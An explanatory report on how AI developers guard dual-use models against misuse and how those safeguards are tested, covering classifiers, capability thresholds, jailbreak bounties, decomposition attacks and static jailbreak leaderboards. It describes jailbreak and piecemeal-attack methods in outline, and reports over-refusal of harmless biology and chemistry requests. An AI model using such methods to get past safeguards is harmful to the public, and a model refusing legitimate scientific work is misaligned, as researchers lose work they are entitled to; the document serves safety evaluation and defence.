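# How far to trust safeguards against misuse as AI models become more capable

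## What are misuse safeguards, and when does safety come to depend on them?

A dual-use capability is one that serves legitimate work but could also serve serious harm. For example, much of what a laboratory must know to make a vaccine against a virus also helps in producing or altering the virus. An AI model that has learned about biological sequences and pathogens can therefore help vaccine researchers, but the same knowledge could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. This example comes from the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a guide by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Computer security also has many dual-use capabilities, since a person who can find a flaw in a program can either repair it or use it to break in.

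Developers find it hard to remove the dangerous part of such an ability and keep the rest, so they mostly release the model with safeguards. A safeguard, which many documents call a mitigation, is a measure that prevents people from using a model to cause harm or makes doing so harder.

Developers call the people they want to stop threat actors, and describe them by skill, money and persistence. A threat actor could be a science graduate working alone or a state programme with expert staff. Uplift is how much better such an actor does at a harmful task with the model than with the other tools they have. Developers measure it against different baselines. As of May 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI used the tools of 2021. A fixed year keeps the baseline constant as tools improve, but it becomes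 a less accurate measure of what an attacker could do without the model. Developers' frameworks also refer to "significant" or "meaningful" uplift without specifying how much that is, so deciding whether a model provides it depends largely on the developer's judgment.

To get uplift from a guarded model, an attacker will usually need a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biology. Developers worry about universal jailbreaks most because, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains, making a biological weapon takes a long time and many steps that often fail, so an attacker would have to keep coming back with questions. One leaked fact gives little help, so Anthropic did not design its protections to withhold single, commonly available facts such as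 the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, though they often do so. OpenAI reached a similar view in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that product, and estimated that an attacker would need to probe the model for weeks or months.

### The layers around a hosted model

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface, so the developer can intervene at several points. The Frontier Model Forum sorts the possible measures by function into five groups: limiting the capability itself, shaping the model's behaviour, detecting and blocking misuse, controlling access, and supporting defences elsewhere in society. It also sorts them by whether they act inside the model, in the system around it, or in the outside world. Developers combine measures because each one is imperfect.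 This helps most when the measures fail for unrelated reasons, since a second filter adds little if it misses the same things as the first.

The earliest layer is the training data. A developer can remove documents on topics such as weaponization before training begins, so that the model never learns from them. But this may also remove useful biology, and a model can sometimes infer the missing information from the harmless material that remains. Developers can also choose not to train for a skill. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that Anthropic avoided training that model on cybersecurity tasks, and expects this to help only for a while.

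The next safeguard is training the model to refuse. The developer shows it examples of harmful requests paired with refusals and rewards the desired answers. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, to refuse all requests for help with weaponization and to leave detailed, actionable instructions out of its answers on dual-use topics. The model still contains the harmful knowledge, however, and further training can undo the refusals or a jailbreak can bypass them. When OpenAI tested the trained model on prompts from red-teamers, who test a system by attacking it as an adversary would, the model alone gave a safe answer about 88% of the time, leaving the rest to safeguards outside the model.

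The most important of those outer layers is the safety classifier, a separate program that scans prompts or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used two in sequence. A fast classifier detected whether an exchange concerned biology, and a slower reasoning model then assessed whether the material was safe to show. They checked the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final output. Anthropic also built its classifiers for Claude Opus 4 from language models, and trained them on synthetic examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly permissible exchanges.

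A classifier can miss a dangerous exchange, for instance when a user has split a project into harmless-looking pieces, or it can block a harmless request (a false positive). Catching more of the dangerous requests generally means blocking more harmless ones. Some developers accept this and set a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that they block in order to miss fewer harmful ones. They often change the size of this band. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that Anthropic had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work in virology and toxicology. A user whose request is blocked may still get an answer from a weaker model. When Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers those about cybersecurity and Opus 5 those about biology,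 according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Such blocks also shut out working biologists, so developers add checks on who the user is. Trusted access schemes give vetted users fewer restrictions than the public. Anthropic runs one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it was building a scheme to give vetted customers detailed answers on dual-use biology, but still no help with weaponization. Identity checks fail when someone uses stolen documents, and location checks fail when someone disguises where they are. A researcher with valid credentials may also have bad intentions, which document checks will not reveal.

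In the last layer, developers review stored conversations after the fact, look for suspicious patterns across many sessions and ban accounts. Reviewers and slower programs can examine an exchange more thoroughly than a real-time classifier can, but they cannot take back an answer the user already has. They also need records to examine. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that users of Claude Fable 5 had to accept that Anthropic would keep their data for 30 days.

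The evidence reviewers find is often ambiguous. In September 2026, Anthropic described a scientist who had used Claude in May while preparing a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The scientist proposed mutations that would make the virus more transmissible and help it escape the immune system. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, the company grew more concerned when it found signs that the work was for a military research body. It admitted that in its biology cases it could not always distinguish weapons work from medical study such as vaccine development, and it blocked the activity and banned the accounts without being certain what the work was for.

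Organisations other than the AI developer also run defences against misuse. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen the sequences and check the customer. In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum noted that no law required them to do this, and that some did not.

### "It cannot" and "it can, but the safeguards hold"

How much a developer relies on these layers depends on its argument for releasing the model. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, explains that a developer can argue either that the model lacks dangerous capabilities or that the release is safe even if the model has them. A full, structured argument of either type, backed by evidence, is called a safety case.

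The argument from inability ("the model cannot do it") rests on tests of the model's knowledge and skill. If it is sound, a jailbreak does little damage, because the model can't help with anything very dangerous. But tests can miss abilities. OpenAI describes its own capability evaluations as a lower bound, since better prompting, further training or additional tools might bring out more than the testers saw. The argument from safeguards ("the model can, but the safeguards hold") requires evidence of how well the layers of safeguards withstand determined attackers. It also requires that nobody steal the model's parameters, because whoever holds them can switch the safeguards off. Anyone can do the same with an open-weight model, because its parameters are available to download, run and modify.

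Developers decide when to change from one argument to the other by setting a capability threshold in advance. This is the level of dangerous ability at which they say stronger safeguards are needed. Until the spring of 2025, the leading companies said their models were below the threshold for biology. Stein-Perlman thought even then that their published test results did not support this.

Anthropic moved first, in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Its CBRN-3 threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic science or engineering background in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on tasks that stand in for parts of that work, and some outside red-teamers told the company that it behaved fundamentally differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic wrote that it "could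 not rule out" the need for stronger protection, though it had not concluded that the model had reached the threshold. It switched on the stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, and kept the option of switching them off if further study showed the model to be less capable. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller step up, stayed under the older protections because Anthropic judged that it was not near the threshold.

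OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as "High" in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Part of its reasoning was that each recent model had been only a little better than the last, and a company that judges each small step separately may pass the threshold without noticing. An OpenAI staff member quoted in Fortune (2025) thought that a release without comprehensive mitigations would have been "deeply irresponsible", although he too could not say for sure that the danger was real. OpenAI used nearly the same wording for GPT-5 in August. By the end of that month Google DeepMind and xAI had also said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities.

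These announcements were decisions about where to put the burden of proof, not findings that the models were dangerous. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic has since said older models such as Opus 4 could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. That does not quite settle the 2025 question, which was about people with little skill, but it is consistent with the company having acted early.

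The quality of the new argument varied a lot between companies. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic and OpenAI had decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, though he did not think either had a complete safety case. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its safeguards, and he found xAI's claims dubious. He also ranks misuse of hosted models well below theft of parameters, and below the risk that future systems will themselves pursue harmful aims.

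### Where the thresholds stand

Anthropic has since replaced its labels with CB-1 and CB-2, where CB stands for chemical and biological. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes both. OpenAI uses the terms High and Critical. Its wording below is from May 2025, as collected by the Frontier Model Forum, and covers only biology and chemistry.

| Label | What the model could do | Where the developer has placed its models |
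|---|---|---|
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | Meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesize a known weapon | Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are at this level |
| CB-2 (Anthropic) | Stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons | Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 fall short of it |
| High (OpenAI) | Give a novice with basic relevant training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 are at this level, as a precaution |
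| Critical (OpenAI) | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, with tools attached, complete the engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 are below it |

For Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training. In September 2026, it went further and judged that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities. Three weeks later, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it "treats" the model as having them, and it takes the same position on Claude Sonnet 5.5 in its Transparency Hub. For known weapons, then, Anthropic no longer argues that its models are safe because they are unable to help.

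For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic still relies on its judgment that its models fall short of the capability threshold, CB-2. It holds that judgment about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and it gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. It applied them to Opus 5.5 too, reasoning that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for these weapons, so earlier and later judgments may not be directly comparable. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR noted that the decision depended on labour-intensive evaluations, and knew of no automated test for CB-2 newer than one from May 2026.

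Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model. Anthropic offers Fable to the general public and gives direct access to Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards, only to people and organizations it has vetted. The layers described above are therefore the only things preventing an anonymous Fable user from using the abilities that Anthropic attributes to Mythos. When a developer could truthfully say that its model lacked such abilities, a classifier that missed some misuse was little more than a product defect. Once a model has them, a developer that overestimates its classifier also underestimates the danger.

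## How are safeguards tested against people trying to get past them?

When a developer justifies releasing a model by pointing to its safeguards, someone has to measure how well those safeguards work. Developers and outside groups use methods ranging from sending the model a fixed list of questions to paying strangers to attack it for months. Their results can differ because safeguards that stop one kind of attacker may do little against another.

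### Fixed sets of prompts

In the cheapest test, testers send the model a list of harmful requests and count how many it refuses. They also include harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) provides a list of 542 biology test prompts. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote them by hand, and each prompt was included only if reviewers agreed on it over three rounds. The most dangerous group has 249 prompts, on topics such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens, and the team thinks a model should refuse these to every ordinary user. Another 149 concern dual-use research that a vetted scientist might legitimately need. The other 144 are harmless, but many are deliberately borderline. The writers varied tone, length and directness so that a model could not do well simply by reacting to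 alarming words.

The team gave these prompts to 52 models from ten developers, ten times each. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the harmful prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, and its mistakes were concentrated on prompts near the line between harmless and harmful. Several other Claude models refused over 90% of the harmful prompts and still answered more than 85% of the harmless ones, so models that refuse most harmful prompts differ in how many harmless ones they also refuse.

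A model with a high average refusal rate can still fail on a whole category of harmful prompts. One theme, which the team leaves unnamed for safety, made up 42–45% of the harmful prompts that the four most cautious models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. Scores also go out of date quickly. When the team repeated the test on four models in July 2026, weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on harmful prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%. GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's had barely changed. A developer can change the safeguards around a hosted model without renaming it, so a published score describes the system only at the time of the test.

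The best open-weight model in the study refused only 47.1% of the harmful prompts. Newer open-weight models may do better, but developers' own figures are hard to compare with BioTIER's. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the company's open-weight model Beam refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Those figures are averages over several kinds of harm and the turns of a conversation, so they do not show how Beam handles biology.

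BioTIER tests models with single, plain questions and no jailbreak attempts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists jailbreak resistance among the things still to be added to the test. The scores therefore show how models respond to someone who simply asks. They may also overrate systems that react to vocabulary. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes a separate test in which some research tasks conceal a hazard. Refusals in that test depended more on a request's wording than on its biology, so a model might refuse a task with suspicious keywords but miss a hazard inside a protein structure file.

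### Attackers who know the defence

Testers can also use a fixed list of known jailbreaks, which is called a static attack. A developer can train a classifier on published jailbreaks until it blocks them all, but a slightly different version may still get through. Real attackers look at what the system blocked, change their approach and try again, and they do this after the developer has committed to a design. An adaptive attack imitates this process. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the original studies had reported that almost no attack succeeded.

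Testers should also know how the defence works. Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that attackers know a system's design, because a defence that depends on a secret design fails as soon as somebody learns it. Nasr and colleagues apply this assumption to language models and also give the attacker ample computing power, since they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. For a hosted model, the effort matters too, because a safeguard that took a skilled person a month to beat would fail by their standard but still stop most people, particularly if the developer banned accounts along the way. Telling testers about the design also partly makes up for their limited time, as an attacker may keep trying for far longer than any test lasts.

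In expert red-teaming, a developer gives its own specialists, a contractor or a government institute access to the guarded model, usually with some account of the safeguards. The experts record which attacks worked, how much effort they took and what they obtained from the model. They can find weaknesses that no existing list contains, but the results depend heavily on who the few experts are, and outsiders can seldom check the findings. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain that many of these campaigns are private and are reported publicly only in terse summaries that nobody could reproduce.

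### The Constitutional Classifiers bounty

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses, so many more people can take part in the testing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's, the best documented bounty for AI safeguards. The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which a language model used to generate their training examples. One classifier read the user's prompt, and a second read the answer as the model produced it and could stop it before it was finished.

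Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. It counted 183 of them as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Over two months they put in an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the company reports "over 3,000" hours. The researchers estimated the hours from usage logs and then adjusted the figure using participants' own reports, which they acknowledge may have made the estimate too high.

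The participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as a typical answer from a version of the model with no safeguards, and a universal jailbreak had to pass on all ten questions. The participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could also submit a jailbreak, learn which answers had passed, and try again. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak answered, and paid $95,000 in total.

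None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six when answers needed only half as much detail as the unguarded model gave. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six even with all their reports combined. The questions varied widely in difficulty. Four reports answered the hardest and more than thirty answered the easiest, so the same system would have looked much weaker with ten easier questions.

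One report seemed at first to show the model answering every question. The researchers traced this to a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged the answer. The product failed even though the classifier worked, which is a good reason to test the deployed system and not just its parts.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version with smaller classifiers and a much longer list of permitted content, and tested it on chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. People often remember these figures along with the 3,000 hours,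 but the bounty hunters spent those hours attacking the prototype and had not attacked the second version.

According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the web page that accompanied the paper, from 3 to 10 February 2025 the company let the public try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The company had offered prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 and paid $55,000 in total.

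Anthropic gives two reasons why the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants could check each answer with an automatic grader, whereas someone making a weapon could find out whether an answer was right only by trying it in a laboratory. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those users found. Both points are fair, but they are arguments for monitoring and fast repair and do not make the classifiers themselves any stronger.

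While the demonstration was running, the software developer Simon Willison objected to Anthropic's goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap, and the results gave his objection some support. HackerOne, which ran the contest, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that two of the four winners passed all eight levels using several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic did not count these as universal, but the two winners still got detailed answers to every question.

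### The 2026 successor

Anthropic's researchers kept attacking their own design and found that some exchanges were harmful as a whole, although neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded by replacing the two separate classifiers with one that reads the prompt and answer together. The new classifier was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run.

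To reduce the computation needed, the researchers added a small classifier that screens all the traffic and sends about a tenth of it to the better one. Flagged traffic only gets a second check, so they could make the first classifier oversensitive without refusing more users. In the final version, they replaced the first classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes, which adds almost no computation. The probe also makes rather different mistakes from a separate classifier, so the two together caught more attacks than either did alone.

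The researchers ran a bounty on each design, this time with eight questions. They called a weakness "high-risk" if a single attack got the model to answer more than five of them with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk weaknesses found | Per 1,000 attack queries | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Running cost (oldest design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
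| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier first, better one second | 5 | 0.0088 | None in the bounty | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe first, better classifier second | 1 | 0.0051 | None | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design and found one high-risk weakness, which took 30 hours to discover. The cost saving is large and hard to dispute. The ranking by robustness is less certain, because the last three rows are based on two, five and one discoveries, and the researchers changed the questions and the payment scheme partway through. The paper also compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% in 2025, but the team's rebuilt copy of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so little of the improvement can come from the new architecture.

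Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but a footnote in the paper reports that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. This matters more than any of the numbers in the table, because the bounty measured only what its participants could do, and more capable people existed. Statistics can partly determine how much to conclude from a test that finds nothing, but they can't correct for the absence of the strongest attackers.

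### Automated search

Developers can automate attacks on a model. In most of these tests, one language model proposes a prompt, a grader scores the target's response, and the program uses the score to choose the next prompt. Developers can make thousands of attempts this way and repeat the whole test after every change to a safeguard. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests on which an attack got real help.

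Automated testing finds only attacks that score well on its chosen measure, and these tend to be variations on tricks its designers already know. Sharma and colleagues used automated attacks both to train and to test their classifiers, which could have made the test too easy. To guard against this, they set aside for testing 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. These attempts were still fixed before the test, so they did not adapt to the classifiers' responses.

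Automated attacks can also require many queries. Nasr and colleagues mention one well-known method that needs 500 rounds of 512 queries, or about 256,000, to tune a single short string of text. Someone attacking a hosted model from an ordinary account would have trouble sending that many without attracting attention. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues judged that skilled people still routinely beat the automated methods. That judgment may not last, because language models have become much stronger since then, which should have improved automated attacks that use them. The experts who broke Anthropic's third design were already combining automated methods with their own attacks.

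### Harmful projects in harmless pieces

All of these tests check whether the model gives a harmful answer to a harmful request. An attacker can try to avoid making such a request by splitting a project into small questions, each of which a student might ask, and combining the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of the man who set off a vehicle bomb in Las Vegas in January 2025. He had reportedly asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and the law on fireworks, but he had not asked it how to build a bomb.

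To measure the danger, the researchers needed questions that met three conditions. A strong model with safeguards had to refuse them, or there would be nothing to get around. A weak model without safeguards had to fail on them, or an attacker would have no use for the strong one. A strong model without safeguards had to be able to answer them, or the test would be impossible. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing biology questions into about 4,800 more dangerous ones. They kept those where strong models agreed on the answer, then those that Claude refused, and finally those that weak models failed, which left fifty biology questions.

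The attack then paired a weak model on the attacker's own computer with a guarded model that answered the innocent-looking pieces. GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best ordinary jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and the piecemeal attack raised it to 50.6%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the piecemeal attack raised the score from 3% to 46%, about the same as the best jailbreak. Jailbreaks did better against models that refused less, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the piecemeal attack was most useful against the models with the strictest refusals.

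The questions are multiple-choice and the weak model alone did about as well as random guessing, so the uplift is the difference between the guessing rate and 50.6%. Reading these percentages as a rise from almost nothing would exaggerate the gain. Choosing the right option is also very different from completing a laboratory project.

Filters that read one prompt at a time did badly. Brown and colleagues scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means perfectly separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. A standard open classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the piecemeal questions. After further training on examples of exactly these attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76.

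They then tried judging the user instead of the prompt. Their program searched each user's history, kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts and had a language model consider them together. With a larger model as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.86. False alarms still increased sharply when only a small share of a user's questions were harmful. The approach also depends on the company being able to connect all of a person's questions, which it cannot do if that person has several accounts.

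### Grading the answers

Testing a safeguard requires deciding whether each answer was harmful. In BioTIER, three small language models vote yes or no on whether an answer contains the substance of what the user asked for, and they agreed in about 96% of cases. An answer that contains it counts as harmful even with a warning or disclaimer. The graders do not judge accuracy or completeness, so the score shows how much a model would say, not how useful its answers would have been.

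Sharma and colleagues tried to measure usefulness with a rubric for each question. They listed the main points in answers from an unguarded model, then had a language model give marks for each point that appeared in a jailbroken answer. Participants soon learned to exploit this. Some reworded the question until it was nearly harmless, and some got the model to write answers long enough to cover enough of the points. The researchers concluded that the grading had been easier to exploit than the classifiers, and that many high-scoring answers were much less helpful than their marks suggested. The automatic grader in the public demonstration erred in the other direction, sometimes refusing to read the harmful text it was meant to mark. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions.

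Answers about biology are harder to grade because they can be long, fluent and detailed but wrong at the one step that matters. A rubric taken from a model's own answers will contain that model's errors, so answers that repeat them will earn marks. Brown and colleagues face a similar problem because they treat an answer as correct when several strong models agree on it. Sharma and colleagues admit that their rubrics had difficulty separating ordinary knowledge from information a person could act on. It takes someone who has worked with the organisms or methods to notice that a protocol would fail, or that a short, unimpressive remark reveals the hard part.

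Vaccaro and colleagues note that experts also disagree widely over how much AI adds to biological risk, and that human raters have gaps in their knowledge and biases in their judgment. Experts may be most useful for writing the questions and checking a sample of the automatic grades, particularly those near the pass mark.

### When the measures disagree

Suppose testers try 50 attack methods on each of two systems, with ten harmful questions per method, which makes 500 attempts per system. On system A, 49 methods fail completely and one gets answers to all ten questions, for an attack success rate of 2%. On system B, 30 methods get an answer to one question each, for a rate of 6%. A is three times as safe by attack success rate, but B is safer by universality, because an attacker who finds the one working method on A can then ask it anything, while each new question on B may need a new method.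 B would usually be safer against a biological weapons project, which involves many steps, unless its 30 successes together cover all ten questions and the attacker is patient enough to collect them.

In the bounties that Cunningham and colleagues ran, different measures gave different rankings of two safeguard designs. The second and third designs in their table had almost the same rate of weaknesses per query. Attackers found one universal jailbreak in the second and none in the third, which favors the third. But that jailbreak took 100 hours to find, while each high-risk weakness in the third took an average of 33 hours, which favors the second. The final design had the lowest rate of weaknesses of all but refused more harmless traffic than the second or third.

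Attack success rates are particularly hard to compare between studies because they depend on which attacks and questions the testers chose. Sharma and colleagues found that attacks on Claude with only its ordinary safety training succeeded 14% of the time on prompts from the bounty and 86% of the time on the set of synthetic attacks. Even a version with no safety training reached only 16% on the bounty prompts, because participants had often changed the meaning of the question to get it past the classifiers. We can therefore learn very little from a rate of 2% unless we know what an unprotected model would have scored on the same prompts.

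The number of hours it takes to break a safeguard is a closer measure of how much work an attacker faces, which is what a developer wants to know. That number depends on who the testers are and how much feedback they get, and estimating risk from it takes further assumptions. Bounty payments give a rough price in dollars, but only for people with no strong reason to continue. Sharma and colleagues point out that their participants got paid for reaching half the detail of an unguarded model and might have gone further for more money. A group that wanted a weapon could value the result at far more than $15,000.

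A jailbreak may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two successful attacks affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. A successful attacker may therefore get a much weaker assistant, whose mistakes a novice cannot detect. The researchers find this only partly reassuring, because the large difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

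False positives need the same care. The 0.38 percentage point rise in refusals is an average that includes everyone who uses Claude for letters and homework, so it can understate the effect on scientists. Sharma and colleagues found the increase more noticeable on chemistry questions. A fairer figure would be the share of working chemists' and biologists' requests that are refused, since they bear nearly all of the burden.

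### Harmful text and actual help

Vaccaro and colleagues' more basic objection is that red-teaming stops as soon as harmful text appears, so nobody learns whether a person could use it. Reports also rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could find through a web search. If a search turns up the same material, a jailbreak that extracts it adds little danger.

The researchers propose experiments in which some people attempt a safe stand-in for the harmful task with ordinary tools, others attempt it with the model, and the model also attempts it alone. They then divide the score of the people who had the model by the score of those who did not. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and 5 means people did five times as well with the model. If people without the model cannot do the task at all, the ratio is infinite, and the researchers treat this as a warning that the model has created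 a new ability.

The reply is that a classifier is meant to keep certain text from reaching the user, so a test should check whether that text gets through. What a person could do with the text is a question about the model's abilities, which a developer can study separately with the safeguards turned off. Marshall and colleagues add that studies with human subjects are slow, expensive and limited by ethics, so they cannot replace tests that a developer can run on every model. Results for three of the four models they retested changed considerably within weeks, so a study that took months would often describe safeguards that no longer existed.

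A safeguard test works only if its forbidden questions are the right ones. If a textbook already answers them, the test counts a harmless leak as a failure and a pointless refusal as a success, no matter how many hours attackers spend on it. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered. Brown and colleagues partly account for what is already available by removing every question that a weak, freely available model can answer, but they did not check whether a person with a search engine could answer the rest.

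## What does it show when testers find no way through?

In June and July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran the same jailbreaks against hosted models from four companies. The jailbreaks worked hundreds of times on two of the companies' newest models and never on two others. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the test in enough detail to judge how much the lack of successful jailbreaks shows about those two models' safeguards.

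The team started with 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from jailbreaks shared in papers, code repositories and online forums. Each attack, or "variant", combines several blocks in a fixed way, and the blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. A program drew 1,000 variants at random, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500 by hand, favouring blocks that tend to work in practice. All the attacks were static, meaning that they did not change in response to the model.

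The team tried the variants on 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Half of the requests state an obviously harmful aim. The other half state no aim but ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, and two outside specialists reviewed each of those. Without a jailbreak, the models almost never complied. Grok 4.5 did worst, answering 15 of the 360 requests at least once in ten tries.

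Running every variant on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues screened them in three stages, separately for each model and domain. A variant first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests, then on at least 12 of 24 new ones. Variants that passed both stages were run on all 72 requests, and those that succeeded on at least 75% (54 requests) counted as universal jailbreaks. This definition is looser than the one in Anthropic's bounty, which required answers to all ten questions. The screening loses few good attacks. With an accurate grader, a variant that works on 75% of requests would pass the first stage about 97% of the time.

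| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-chosen variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which the team had tested two weeks earlier, also yielded none.

A variant appears in this table if it was universal in even one domain, and results differed a lot between domains. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain cost only $58 to develop, but the technical report's cost table shows no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models. All four companies seem to guard biology with a filter that they do not always use elsewhere. When the team sent plain requests,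 each company's system blocked most of the biological ones before the model wrote anything, but Google's and Grok's systems blocked none of the cybersecurity ones.

Grok's biology safeguards had apparently improved only recently. Ten of the expert's variants were universal in biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, and random search found more in total. A claim that a new model is "safer" than the last one therefore needs to specify the domain.

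### What a thousand failures rule out

Suppose that a share p of all possible variants would work on a model. One random draw then fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n failures, the conventional 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a run of failures would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

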